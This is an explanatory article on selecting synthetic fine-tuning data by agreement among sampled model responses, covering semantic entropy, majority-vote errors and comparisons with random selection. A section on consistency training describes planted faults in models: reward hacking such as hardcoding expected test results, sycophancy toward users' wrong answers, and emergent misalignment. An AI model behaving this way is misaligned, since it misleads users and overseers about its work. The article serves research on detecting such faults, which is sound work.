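The student model in these tests was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for matching the stored answer. When the stored answer was wrong, this training penalised correct solutions. The same filter may have a different effect on ordinary fine-tuning with written responses.

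### Rating an open-ended prompt by its worst response

A request for a short story has no stored answer to compare responses against. For such prompts, Yu and colleagues adapt an existing method called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). A model writes K responses, and a reward model scores each one. The prompt's score is the lowest of these, presumably because a confusing prompt will eventually produce a bad response.

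If each prompt is rated by its lowest score, a prompt whose responses score 7, 7, 6 and 7 rates 6, while one whose responses score 9, 9, 9 and 2 rates only 2, although its best responses are better. This makes sense if the developer plans to train on a response chosen at random, but less sense if the developer will keep only the best one. K, the number of responses sampled, also has to be the same for every prompt, because the lowest of 64 scores will usually be lower than the lowest of eight.

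Applying a single threshold to all topics changed the topic mix, so the team wrote 32 new prompts from each pair of examples and kept the one with the highest rating. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on preferred and rejected responses to those prompts. Its average win rate rose from 53.9% without the filter to 54.7% with it. The gain came entirely from AlpacaEval 2.0, while results on Arena-Hard fell slightly with both graders. The filter helped more on human-written prompts from WildChat, raising the average from 46.8% to 50.7%. The team attributes this to human prompts being noisier, which leaves more for a filter to remove.

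### Dropping what the student already knows

Some filters also drop prompts with perfect agreement. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026), a model writes questions from a list of topics, along with a rationale and a candidate answer for each. The filter first tests whether each question is well formed by checking that the model reaches the candidate answer again in a fresh context and when answering a paraphrase of the question.

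Questions that pass then go through what the team calls a consensus gate. The student answers each question G times, and the gate measures how often it gives the candidate answer:

agreement = student responses that match the candidate answer / G

The team drops a question if agreement is 1. The teacher in this method is an averaged copy of the student that also sees the rationale and candidate answer, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. When the student already answers correctly every time, the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same, so the student has little to learn. The model writes new questions in each round, and the gate tests them on the current student, so the questions that pass tend to get harder as the student improves.

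The gate removes a question only when every sampled response agrees with the candidate answer. If the student gives the same answer every time, but one that differs from the candidate answer, agreement is 0 and the question stays. Keeping the question is useful if the candidate answer is right and harmful if it is wrong.

The team added the filters one at a time with Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, and measured accuracy on MMLU:

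| Training data | MMLU |
|---|---|
| No self-training | 37.5% |
| All generated questions | 42.7% |
| Questions that passed the two checks | 45.4% |
| The same, with the consensus gate | 47.7% |

The gate's 2.3-point effect is well above the standard deviation of 0.8 across repeat runs of the full method. It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary fine-tuning. In the same study, fine-tuning directly on generated answers raised MMLU by only 0.8 points, and Sick and colleagues did not report testing the gate with that kind of training.

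When the generator and student are different models, agreement among the generator's responses is evidence that its answer is reliable. Agreement among the student's responses, if they match that answer, suggests that the student doesn't need the example. The most useful factual examples are therefore likely to be those on which the generator is consistent and the student isn't. Easy examples may still be worth keeping to teach a format or a tone.

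### Grouping answers with different wording

Counting matches is harder for free text than for responses that end in a number, because two responses can give the same answer in different words. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) put two responses in the same group if each entails the other. A small classifier reads both responses with the question and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. It then repeats the test in the opposite direction.

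The question has to be included because a one-word answer such as "Paris" implies nothing on its own. Implication has to be checked in both directions because a specific answer can imply a vaguer one. "He died in March 1820" implies "He died in 1820", but not the reverse. A new response has to be compared with only one member of each existing group, which saves time. The researchers checked the classifier by labelling 300 responses themselves, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

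Once the responses are in groups, semantic entropy measures how widely they are spread. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the responses in each group, then:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Kuhn and colleagues used the model's probabilities for the responses, but a developer who sees only the text can use how often each answer appears among the samples. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers and 0.33 if the first two are grouped.

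Suppose eight samples fall into groups of 6, 1 and 1. The majority share is 6/8, or 0.75, and the entropy is:

−(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.125 ln 0.125 + 0.125 ln 0.125) = 0.216 + 0.260 + 0.260 = 0.74 nats

(A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.) Other groupings of eight samples give:

| Group sizes | Majority share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6, 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 6, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
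| 4, 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| Eight groups of 1 | 0.13 | 2.08 |

Majority share and entropy can disagree. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than the 6, 1, 1 grouping but gives much less reason to trust either answer. Majority share is the better measure for deciding whether to train on the most common answer, while entropy better indicates whether the model is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, present entropy as a detector of arbitrary wrong answers, which are only some of the false statements models make. It can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because the entropy is then zero.

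Errors in grouping change both measures. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested common grouping tools on sets of 1,000 pairs chosen to expose their weaknesses. On pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, entailment classifiers gave an average similarity of only 0.29. If such a classifier split the group of six above into four and two, the majority share would fall from 0.75 to 0.50, and the filter would drop a good example.

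Comparing vectors can instead group answers that contradict each other. When one answer in each pair was a copy of the other with the key fact changed, the average similarity between their vectors was 0.91. A filter could therefore put "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" in one group and count them as perfect agreement. Hoche and colleagues trained their own comparison model, which reads each answer together with the question. With this model, the average chance that a wrong answer would get a higher uncertainty score than a right one was 76%, compared with 68% for the best existing method.

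Ordinary tools do fairly well on less selective samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared entailment and vector methods with a person's grouping of the same responses, and the methods matched the person's grouping on roughly 80 to 90% of pairs. A developer can run the same check by grouping the responses to about 50 prompts by hand.

### Open questions and the parts that can be compared

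Good prompts can also produce low agreement. If a user asks for ideas for a weekend in Porto, eight good replies could suggest eight different plans. Grouping whole replies would give a majority share of 0.13, the lowest possible, and the filter would drop the prompt. Across a whole pool, the filter would remove brainstorming, creative writing and advice, and keep mostly questions with short answers. *Semantic Voting* (2025) similarly notes that majority voting works only where answers can be matched exactly, as in arithmetic or multiple-choice questions.

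To get around this, Wang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the method could extend to open text with a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Two weekend plans can differ without contradicting each other, so the developer can limit the comparison to the parts of a reply that should stay the same. Suppose a tenant asks what to do about a landlord who is keeping the deposit because the paint has faded, and a model writes eight replies.

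| Part of the reply | Results | Majority share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to help or refuse | 8 help | 1.00 |
| Whether tenants must pay for ordinary fading | 7 no, 1 yes | 0.88 |
| Recommended next step | 4 ask for an itemised list, 2 write a formal letter, 2 contact the deposit scheme | 0.50 |

The fact and the decision to help are stable. The advice varies, but a tenant could sensibly take all three steps, so the 0.50 isn't a problem. It would be a problem if half the replies recommended withholding the last month's rent and the other half warned against it. If five replies had helped and three had refused, the stored reply's decision would depend partly on chance, and a student trained on many such prompts would get mixed examples of when to refuse. Tone, order and choice of examples can vary freely.

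Longer replies contain many facts. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, splits each reply into short claims and measures how far two replies overlap:

agreement = claims in both replies / claims in either reply

If two replies make three claims each and share two of them, they make four distinct claims in total, so their agreement is 2/4, or 0.5. This measure penalises replies that include different true facts, so counting contradictions would be better for selecting data. In tests on 600 responses from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the agreement measure predicted errors only weakly. It gave a wrong response a worse score than a right one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

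### Using responses from several models

The samples don't have to come from one model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CrowdSelect*, used a public collection in which 19 models had answered the same prompts and three reward models had scored the answers. They compare the scores, not the answers themselves, and rate each prompt in three ways:

- Difficulty is the average score with the sign reversed, so a prompt is difficult if most models answer it badly.
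- Separability is the variance of the scores.
- Stability measures how closely the ranking by score follows model size within each family of models.

The method groups the prompts into ten clusters by meaning, combines the three ratings with double weight on stability, and takes the same number of top-scoring prompts from each cluster. The student trains on the highest-scoring response to each of the 1,000 selected prompts.

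Separability is close to the reverse of an agreement filter, since it favours prompts on which the models differ most. Llama 3.2 3B scored 5.06 on MT-Bench after training on the prompts with the highest variance and 4.73 after training on those with the lowest. This result is compatible with the case for agreement because the two methods compare different things. The 19 models range from weak to strong, so differences between their scores can show that a prompt takes skill to answer. When eight responses from one model differ, the cause is more likely to be the model's uncertainty.

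The full method did better than random selection with all four students, but part of its advantage came from variety. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the results were:

| Selection | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.36 | 74.8 |
| Random, from ten clusters | 6.44 | 80.9 |
| CrowdSelect | 7.10 | 85.5 |

Clustering alone produced more than half of the gain on Arena-Hard but very little of the gain on MT-Bench. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct scored 7.13 on MT-Bench with CrowdSelect, about the same as before any training. DeepSeek-V3 graded both benchmarks, so the results also depend on its preferences.

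Having 19 models to choose from also improved the responses. When Li and colleagues took every training response from one large model instead, either Llama 3.1 405B or Qwen2.5 72B, the students did worse on Arena-Hard in 23 of 24 comparisons. Even a very strong model does not write the best response to every prompt, at least as scored by the reward models. Running many models takes more compute, but the team avoided this by using an existing collection of responses.

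### Combining agreement with a grader's score

Agreement and grading can catch different problems. A grader may give a high score to a fluent reply that cites an invented court case, but if the model invents a different case each time, the samples will disagree. Eight replies can also agree on a correct fact and all be padded, rude or in the wrong format, which a grader can penalise. Combining the two methods helps less when the grader and the generator have learned the same error, because the generator may repeat it in every sample and the grader may then accept it.

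To find out whether agreement adds anything, a developer can look at labelled conversations that the grader has already passed. In the worked example, a typical sample of 300 conversations has 180 good and 120 bad ones, and the grader passes 162 of the good and 36 of the bad. Suppose these split by majority share as follows:

| Majority share | Good | Bad | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.75 | 138 | 14 | 91% |
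| Below 0.75 | 24 | 22 | 52% |
| All that the grader passed | 162 | 36 | 82% |

Agreement is informative here because it separates a group with 91% precision from one with 52%. If both groups had a precision of about 82%, the extra sampling would be wasted. Dropping the second group would remove 22 of the 36 remaining bad conversations, but also 24 (15%) of the good ones. Some of those 24 probably involve open questions, so it would be better to send the group to a person or a stronger grader than to drop it automatically.

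The same check shows whether each signal's estimate that a response is false is higher for incorrect responses than for correct ones. In Cherif's tests, the estimates from semantic entropy and a model grader were both reversed. The models were very small, but a developer who combined the two signals without checking them would have made the selection worse.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another combination, weighted majority voting, in which each response's vote counts in proportion to a scoring model's confidence in it. If five responses give one answer with a confidence of 0.3 each, and three give another with 0.8 each, the totals are 1.5 and 2.4, and the minority answer wins. This helps when the scoring model gives correct answers higher scores on that kind of question. If its scores only reflect style, the weights can overturn a correct majority.

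It is safer to select the answer by agreement and then use the grader to choose among the responses that reached it. Huang and colleagues kept every solution that reached the most common answer, including any with faulty reasoning. If six of eight responses agree, a grader could instead read those six and keep the one with the soundest explanation.

In *Themis*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied the majority share to ratings instead of responses when choosing data to train a grader. GPT-4 rated each text ten times, and they favoured texts where most of its ratings matched and the most common rating was close to the human one. This agreement measures the grader's noise, not whether the generator would give the same answer again.

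Sampling usually takes more compute than grading, so the developer should normally run the grader first. In the worked example, the grader passes 6,600 of the 10,000 conversations. Sampling eight replies at one turn of each passing conversation takes 52,800 responses, compared with 80,000 for the full set. The developer can reduce the number further by skipping conversations with no fact, decision or recommendation to compare.

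## When the sampled responses agree on something wrong

An agreement filter relies on the model giving the right answer more often than any wrong one. If the model usually makes the same mistake, most of the samples will agree on that wrong answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five independent samples is right if at least three of them are right:

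10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives a 0.32 probability that the majority answer is correct. Voting favours whichever answer the model is more likely to give, and more samples strengthen this effect.

| Samples | Majority right, if each sample is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each sample is right 40% of the time |
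|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. A right answer that the model gives 40% of the time beats three different mistakes at 20% each, but it loses to a single mistake at 60%.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of a wrong vote. Either the model's most likely answer is right but the sample happened to favour another, or the most likely answer is wrong. More samples reduce the first kind of error but can't correct the second. The responses alone generally can't reveal the second kind, because a decisive majority looks equally reliable whether it is right or wrong.

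A filter can therefore increase the share of such mistakes. In this invented example, the developer samples eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts that have two possible answers, and keeps a prompt if at least six of its responses agree.

| How often the model is right | Prompts | Kept with the right answer | Kept with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 700 | 673 | 0 |
| 60% | 200 | 63 | 10 |
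| 10% | 100 | 0 | 96 |

The filter drops 127 of the 200 prompts on which the model is unsure but usually right, and only four of the 100 it nearly always gets wrong. As a result, the prompts it nearly always gets wrong rise from 10% of the pool to 11.4% of the kept set.

### How often the majority is wrong

The majority answer is often wrong on hard problems. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) sampled 64 answers from Qwen3-4B-Base to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The majority answer was wrong on about 25% of all the problems and on 66 of the 134 in the hardest category (49%), which implies it was wrong on about 17% of the rest.

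A small majority is some warning that the agreed answer may be wrong. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, tested the same model on another mathematics set and found that accuracy dropped sharply when the majority was small, which supports using a threshold. They also found that the right answer was often among the 64 samples even when it lost the vote. Some of the prompts that a filter drops could therefore still provide good training examples if the developer had another way to identify the right response.

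### Training repeatedly on the majority

The damage can grow if a model repeatedly trains on its own majority answers. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, and each round of training changes that rate to the probability that the wrong answer wins a majority vote among five samples. The rate would rise from 60% to 68%, then to 81%, 95% and 99.9%, so after four rounds almost every sample would give the same wrong answer.

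Researchers have studied this loop in test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each unlabelled question several times, the majority answer becomes the label, and responses that match it earn a reward. The updated model then answers the questions again. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and compared it with a copy rewarded for matching the true answers. The share of responses that gave the majority answer rose much faster with majority labels. It soon neared its limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

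Training on majority labels still raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, but training on true answers raised it to 62.7%. The 62.7% figure is a ceiling for the method rather than a fair estimate of the model's ability, because the model had trained on the answers to the test questions.

The loop sometimes leaves the model worse than before. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. Majority-vote training lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. When a logic solver checked the responses and the vote gave more weight to those that passed, accuracy rose to 78.5%.

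The same paper used a similar check for mathematics, in which a second model wrote a program to recompute each answer. In the best setting, a response that matched the program's result counted as five votes. Compared with ordinary majority-vote training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy by only 0.2 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems but by 2.0 points on the hardest. The check was only about 73% accurate, and giving verified responses extra votes worked better than discarding all the others. Using a very small model for the check gave worse results than having no check.

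Filtering a pool once does not create this loop, because the wrong answers affect later votes only if the developer uses the student to write or filter the next pool. The student still learns the wrong majority answers, and may give them more often than the generator did. If the generator gives a wrong answer in six of eight samples and the developer trains only on the majority answer, every training example for that prompt is wrong.

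Yu and colleagues' experiments help separate the two problems because some labels stayed fixed throughout training. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on six mathematics and science tests after reinforcement learning on two sets of problems.

| Labels used in training | Existing problems | Synthetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38% | 38% |
| Majority answers, updated during training | 42% | 42% |
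| Majority answers, high-agreement prompts only | 43% | 42% |
| Majority answers, fixed before training | 43% | 41% |
| Reference answers | 51% | 53% |

Setting the labels in advance prevents the loop, but it made little difference here, so most of the gap between majority and reference answers must have another cause, such as mistakes in the original labels. Keeping only prompts with high agreement helped little, if at all.

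RESTRAIN, the paper's proposed method, reached 51.0% on the existing problems and 49.5% on the synthetic ones without reference answers. It gives some credit to less common answers, penalises every response when agreement is very low, and gives less weight to prompts on which the original model was inconsistent. Calculating the prompt weights once worked better than updating them during training. The results suggest that the full set of sampled answers contains useful information that a majority vote discards.

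### Why wrong labels can cancel out

The simplified loop above treats each prompt separately, but an actual training step combines the changes from a whole batch of prompts into one update to the model's weights. Wilson and colleagues argue that this is why majority-vote training often works despite so many wrong labels. In their measurements, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore does little damage by itself, but the damage becomes serious when many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

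To test this, they calculated the updates that majority labels and true labels would produce from the same responses. They compared the directions of updates using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For Qwen3-4B-Base, two true-label updates from separate halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.606, because each half contained different problems. A majority-label update and a true-label update from separate halves had a cosine of 0.600. After correction for the noise from using a limited number of prompts, the estimated cosine between majority-label and true-label updates was 0.999 for this model and between 0.99 and 1.02 for all five models tested.

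The first training batch had 256 prompts, and the majority answer was wrong on 76 of them. Updating the model on these majority answers would still have made it more likely to answer correctly on 82% of those 76 prompts, mainly because of what it would have learned from the other prompts.

The explanation is that unrelated errors partly cancel while the useful signal adds up. With four times as many prompts, the total useful signal is about four times as large, but the total of the unrelated errors is only about twice as large. If the errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal. In a very large batch, the size of the misleading part of the update, relative to the true update, approaches:

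remaining error = ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of prompts with wrong labels. For a single prompt, s_e is the typical size of the error and s_g is the typical size of the true update. ρ_e and ρ_g measure how strongly the errors and the true updates each point in a common direction across prompts. If the errors have no common direction, ρ_e is zero and the remaining error disappears, whatever ε is.

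An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base shows how much the pattern of errors matters. Wilson and colleagues started with true labels and reversed some of them, either at random or by a shared rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table shows the noise-corrected cosine with the true-label update, an estimate that random error can push slightly above 1.

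| Share of labels reversed | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the shared rule pushed the model slightly away from correct answers, while random reversals left the direction unchanged. Majority voting resembled the random case, with a cosine of 0.997.

The model also improved on problems outside the training set. Of the 66 hard MATH-500 problems that began with a wrong majority answer, 13 had a correct one by step 20 of majority-vote training, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. Training on true labels worked better, even though the two kinds of labels gave similar updates at each step. The share of all MATH-500 problems with a correct majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels.

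The favourable result holds only if the errors don't follow a pattern shared across prompts, the labels come from the current version of the model, and the prompts are varied and new. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so Yang and colleagues' model saw the same ones repeatedly, which may be why its accuracy levelled off. Wilson and colleagues found that even with new prompts, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their training runs were short and used one model.

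An ordinary agreement filter only partly meets these conditions, because its labels stay fixed and often come from a different model. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as current ones but produced much less of the update that true labels would give. Yu and colleagues found no such disadvantage in final accuracy, so it is unclear how much this condition matters. Shared errors are the clearer danger, since a misconception about a medicine or a habit of agreeing with the user could affect hundreds of conversations in the same way.

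### Seven consistency methods and four planted faults

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied bad habits of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They deliberately trained faults into open models, then trained the models to be more consistent and measured whether the faults became more or less common. The seven models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each test used one of four faults:

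- **Reward hacking:** exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test results instead of computing them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** giving harmful answers on many topics after training on a narrow kind of bad advice, here risky financial advice.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.
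- **Spurious correlation:** treating any mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign that the review is positive.

Five of the seven methods used the faulty model to write new training text. The first sampled three responses and kept the one the model gave the highest average token probability. The second generated responses in three ways and used a separate ranking model to choose among them. The third was the closest to an agreement filter, since it kept an answer only if it matched the model's answer in at least one other format. The fourth had the model revise its own draft. The fifth had the model score its response and added the score to the training text.

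The other two methods used pairs of prompts, one plain and one with wording that encouraged the fault. One method trained the model to give the same output to both prompts, and the other trained its internal activations to match.

The study included 602 runs, according to the paper. The effects varied so much that Africa and Mani mainly counted how often the fault became less common.

| Planted fault | Runs | Runs in which the fault became less common |
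|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

The runs in this table add up to 682, not the paper's total of 602. The paper seems to include 80 runs for the two paired-prompt methods in its total but 160 in its results by fault. Some figures for individual methods also differ between its tables, so the combined results are safer to rely on.

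Among the five methods that wrote new text, reward hacking fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points and sycophancy rose by 4.2. The two faults were about equally common beforehand, at 76% and 78%, so the starting rates don't explain the difference. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a simple, stable habit. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking responses varied widely. This fits the evidence on shared errors from Wilson and colleagues, though neither study tested the connection directly.

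Earlier work found that the paired-prompt methods reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to their models, which often gave sycophantic responses even to the plain prompts. Making a model consistent with those responses would reinforce the sycophancy.

### Selection or a change in the training text

Choosing the highest-scoring response can strengthen a fault if the score favours it. Africa and Mani prove a general version of this. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s misbehaves:

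η(s) = P(misbehaves | score = s)

The highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. So if η never falls as the score rises, the highest-scoring of several independent responses is at least as likely to misbehave as one chosen at random, and adding candidates never lowers that probability. If η never rises with the score, the opposite holds.

For example, suppose half of a model's responses score 8 and half score 6. If 30% of the 8s and 10% of the 6s are sycophantic, a response chosen at random is sycophantic 20% of the time. With three candidates, at least one scores 8 with a probability of 7/8, so the chosen response is sycophantic with a probability of:

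7/8 × 30% + 1/8 × 10% = 27.5%

The result applies equally to scores from a separate grader. A developer can check for the problem by labelling a sample of responses for one fault and comparing how common the fault is at each score.

In the experiments, misbehaviour usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between high- and low-scoring responses, so choosing by score should have had little effect. The faults often changed much more than this. Africa and Mani tried three of the methods on reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B with only one candidate response, which left nothing to select. Reward hacking still fell by 15 to 22 points, compared with 7 to 10 points with 16 candidates.

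They therefore attribute most of the effect to a shift in the training text, though they acknowledge that this is not a complete causal explanation. These methods produce text that differs overall from the model's usual output, so training on it can change the model's behaviour whichever candidate the method picks.

A control experiment supports this for reward hacking and emergent misalignment. The model wrote one response to each prompt at temperature zero and was trained on all of them, without scoring or selection. Reward hacking became less common in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, similar to the results with the consistency methods.

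Sycophancy, by contrast, fell by an average of 0.7 points in the control but rose by an average of about 4 points with the five text-writing methods. Selection or revision may therefore have contributed to the rise. The evidence is limited, because sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control runs. Most of the other methods also sampled more randomly than the control, which could account for part of the difference.

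An external grader did not solve the problem. In another experiment, a separately trained reward model chose the best of several responses, as a developer might when selecting training data. Reward hacking fell in 65% of the runs and emergent misalignment in 75%, but sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs. On average, sycophancy rose slightly, by 1.5 points.

The student's earlier training made a large difference to sycophancy. Across the five text-writing methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by an average of 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. A developer who fine-tunes a base model on filtered conversations may therefore have more reason to worry about sycophancy than one who starts with a chat model, though this comparison covers only one pair of models.

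Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. In ten runs with two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, reward hacking became more common every time, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment always became less common. These runs used only one random seed. All the faults in the study were artificial, and faults that arise in ordinary training might respond differently.

A developer can test whether agreement depends on the user's opinion by sampling replies to a prompt with and without that opinion. In one of the study's examples, a user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14. If eight replies agree with the user, but eight replies to the same question without the suggestion give the correct answer, 7, the difference is evidence of sycophancy. If the model makes the same mistake in both versions, only outside evidence can reveal it.

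## Testing the selected set against random choice

Even after writing a careful rubric, correcting the grader's scores and checking for false majorities, a developer can end up with a training set that is no better for the student than a random one. To test for this directly, the developer can train one copy of the student on the selected conversations and another on a random selection from the same pool. Researchers have run versions of this test for several years, and random choice has been surprisingly hard to beat.

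### Longer answers as a rival explanation

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, asked which simple measurements of a training example predict how much a model gains from it. They tested four:

- Length is the number of tokens in the prompt and answer together.
- Response ratio is the number of tokens in the answer divided by the number in the prompt.
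- Semantic density measures how rare the answer's words are on average.
- Alignment measures how close the prompt and answer are in meaning, using vectors.

For each measure, they sorted the examples and split them into low, middle and high groups with about the same number of tokens, so that training on each group took the same amount of compute. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each group, using samples of about 275,000 examples from Natural Instructions and from FLAN. The 48 training runs covered every combination. They compared the results by measuring perplexity (how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better) and having Claude Sonnet 5 score 100 answers at each checkpoint.

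Response ratio was the most consistent predictor. Its high group clearly improved perplexity, and Claude scored it near the top for both models on both datasets, although the margins of error overlapped heavily.

Alignment looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle group did best. About half of the examples with the highest response ratios were in that middle group, and when the team removed them, the group's advantage disappeared. Removing the best-aligned examples barely changed the results for response ratio. Alignment had partly been a proxy for the relative length of the answer.

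Response ratio should matter because, at equal total length, a higher ratio gives the model more answer text to learn from. In FLAN, the median prompt in the high group had 44 tokens and the median answer 24.5, compared with 113.5 and 3 in the other groups. The study used one random seed and mostly short tasks, and none of its four measures was a grader's score. But a grader that scores long answers higher could produce the same benefit even if its scores didn't reflect quality.

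Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained separate Llama 2 7B models on the examples ChatGPT scored highest (the AlpaGasus method), the examples with the longest responses, and a random selection. GPT-4 compared the models' answers, with each pair shown in both orders. The table shows wins minus losses as a percentage of the test prompts, so zero means equal wins and losses.

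| Pool and number selected | Highest scores against random | Longest against random | Longest against highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | +9.6 | +46.3 | +41.5 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | +15.7 | +35.6 | +28.8 |
| WizardLM, 4,200 | +8.9 | +14.0 | +5.9 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | −2.2 | +28.1 | +28.5 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | +15.8 | +24.7 | +13.5 |

ChatGPT's scores beat random choice in four of the five comparisons, but the longest responses beat ChatGPT's scores in all five.

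GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, which probably inflated these margins. Shen read 50 of the cases in which GPT-4 preferred the long-response model to one trained on all of Alpaca. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. In four, it chose a worse answer because it was more detailed. Shen found the extra detail helpful and was reassured that there were only four errors, but since the answers in 33 cases differed mainly in detail, much of the margin seems to depend on how much a reader values it.

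On seven tests with fixed answers, which avoid this problem, models trained on the Alpaca examples with the longest responses averaged 49.9%, compared with 48.1% for the highest-scored examples and 47.9% for random ones. So length had some value beyond raising GPT-4's ratings, and on these tests selecting by the grader's scores was barely better than selecting at random.

### When higher scores don't mark more useful data

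A more direct approach is to measure how much each example helps and compare that with its score. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection for Code Large Language Models*, did this for 20,000 samples of program code. They had a model with about 1 billion parameters take one training step on a sample, then recorded the change in its loss on a set of programming problems:

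influence = loss before the step − loss after the step

A positive influence means the sample helped. Further training on the more influential half of the samples generally gave better results than training on the other half, so the measure is informative, at least for large groups.

GPT-4o also rated each sample's educational value from 1 to 5. As the rating rose from 1 to 4, average influence tended to fall, though it rose on Java problems. Both changes were tiny, and Xing and colleagues concluded that the ratings did not separate more useful samples from less useful ones. Up to 90% of the samples scored 1 or 2, which left few high-scoring samples to examine.

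This was pre-training on raw code, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning on conversations, though one part of it probably does. A sample's influence on one kind of programming problem often had little relation to its influence on another, and for some pairs of tasks the relation was negative. If usefulness depends this much on the task, a single quality score can't rank a pool well for every purpose.

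In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, Shin and Kim (2026) found a similar gap in a company's process for turning conference talks into question-and-answer pairs for training. One optional stage corrects the transcript before a model writes the pairs. Another uses a grader to decide which finished pairs to keep, rewrite or drop. Shin and Kim made four versions of the data from the same 40 Korean sessions on medicine and finance.

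Four model graders and six experts scored samples of each version on a scale of 1 to 5. Six small models then answered 115 questions, each time with the three most relevant pairs from one version as context. Each answer received full, half or no marks.

| Version | Model graders | Experts | Accuracy with the pairs to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 3.81 | 3.36 | 0.767 |
| Corrected transcript only | 3.90 | 3.46 | 0.706 |
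| Filter only | 3.84 | 3.46 | 0.785 |
| Both stages | 3.99 | 3.58 | 0.748 |

The graders and the experts both preferred the version with both stages, yet it gave slightly lower accuracy than the version with neither. The filter alone did best, but its gain of 0.018 was too small to be significant after correcting for the study's nine comparisons. It left about two-thirds of the pairs unchanged and seldom altered a fact in the rest, so it had little chance to add knowledge.

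Looking up facts is different from learning from examples, so a filter that improves tone or formatting could help a student without raising accuracy on the lookup test. Shin and Kim relied mainly on that test, but they also ran a small fine-tuning check, which showed no difference between the versions either. The safest reading is that agreement between experts and graders about quality doesn't show whether the data will improve a model.

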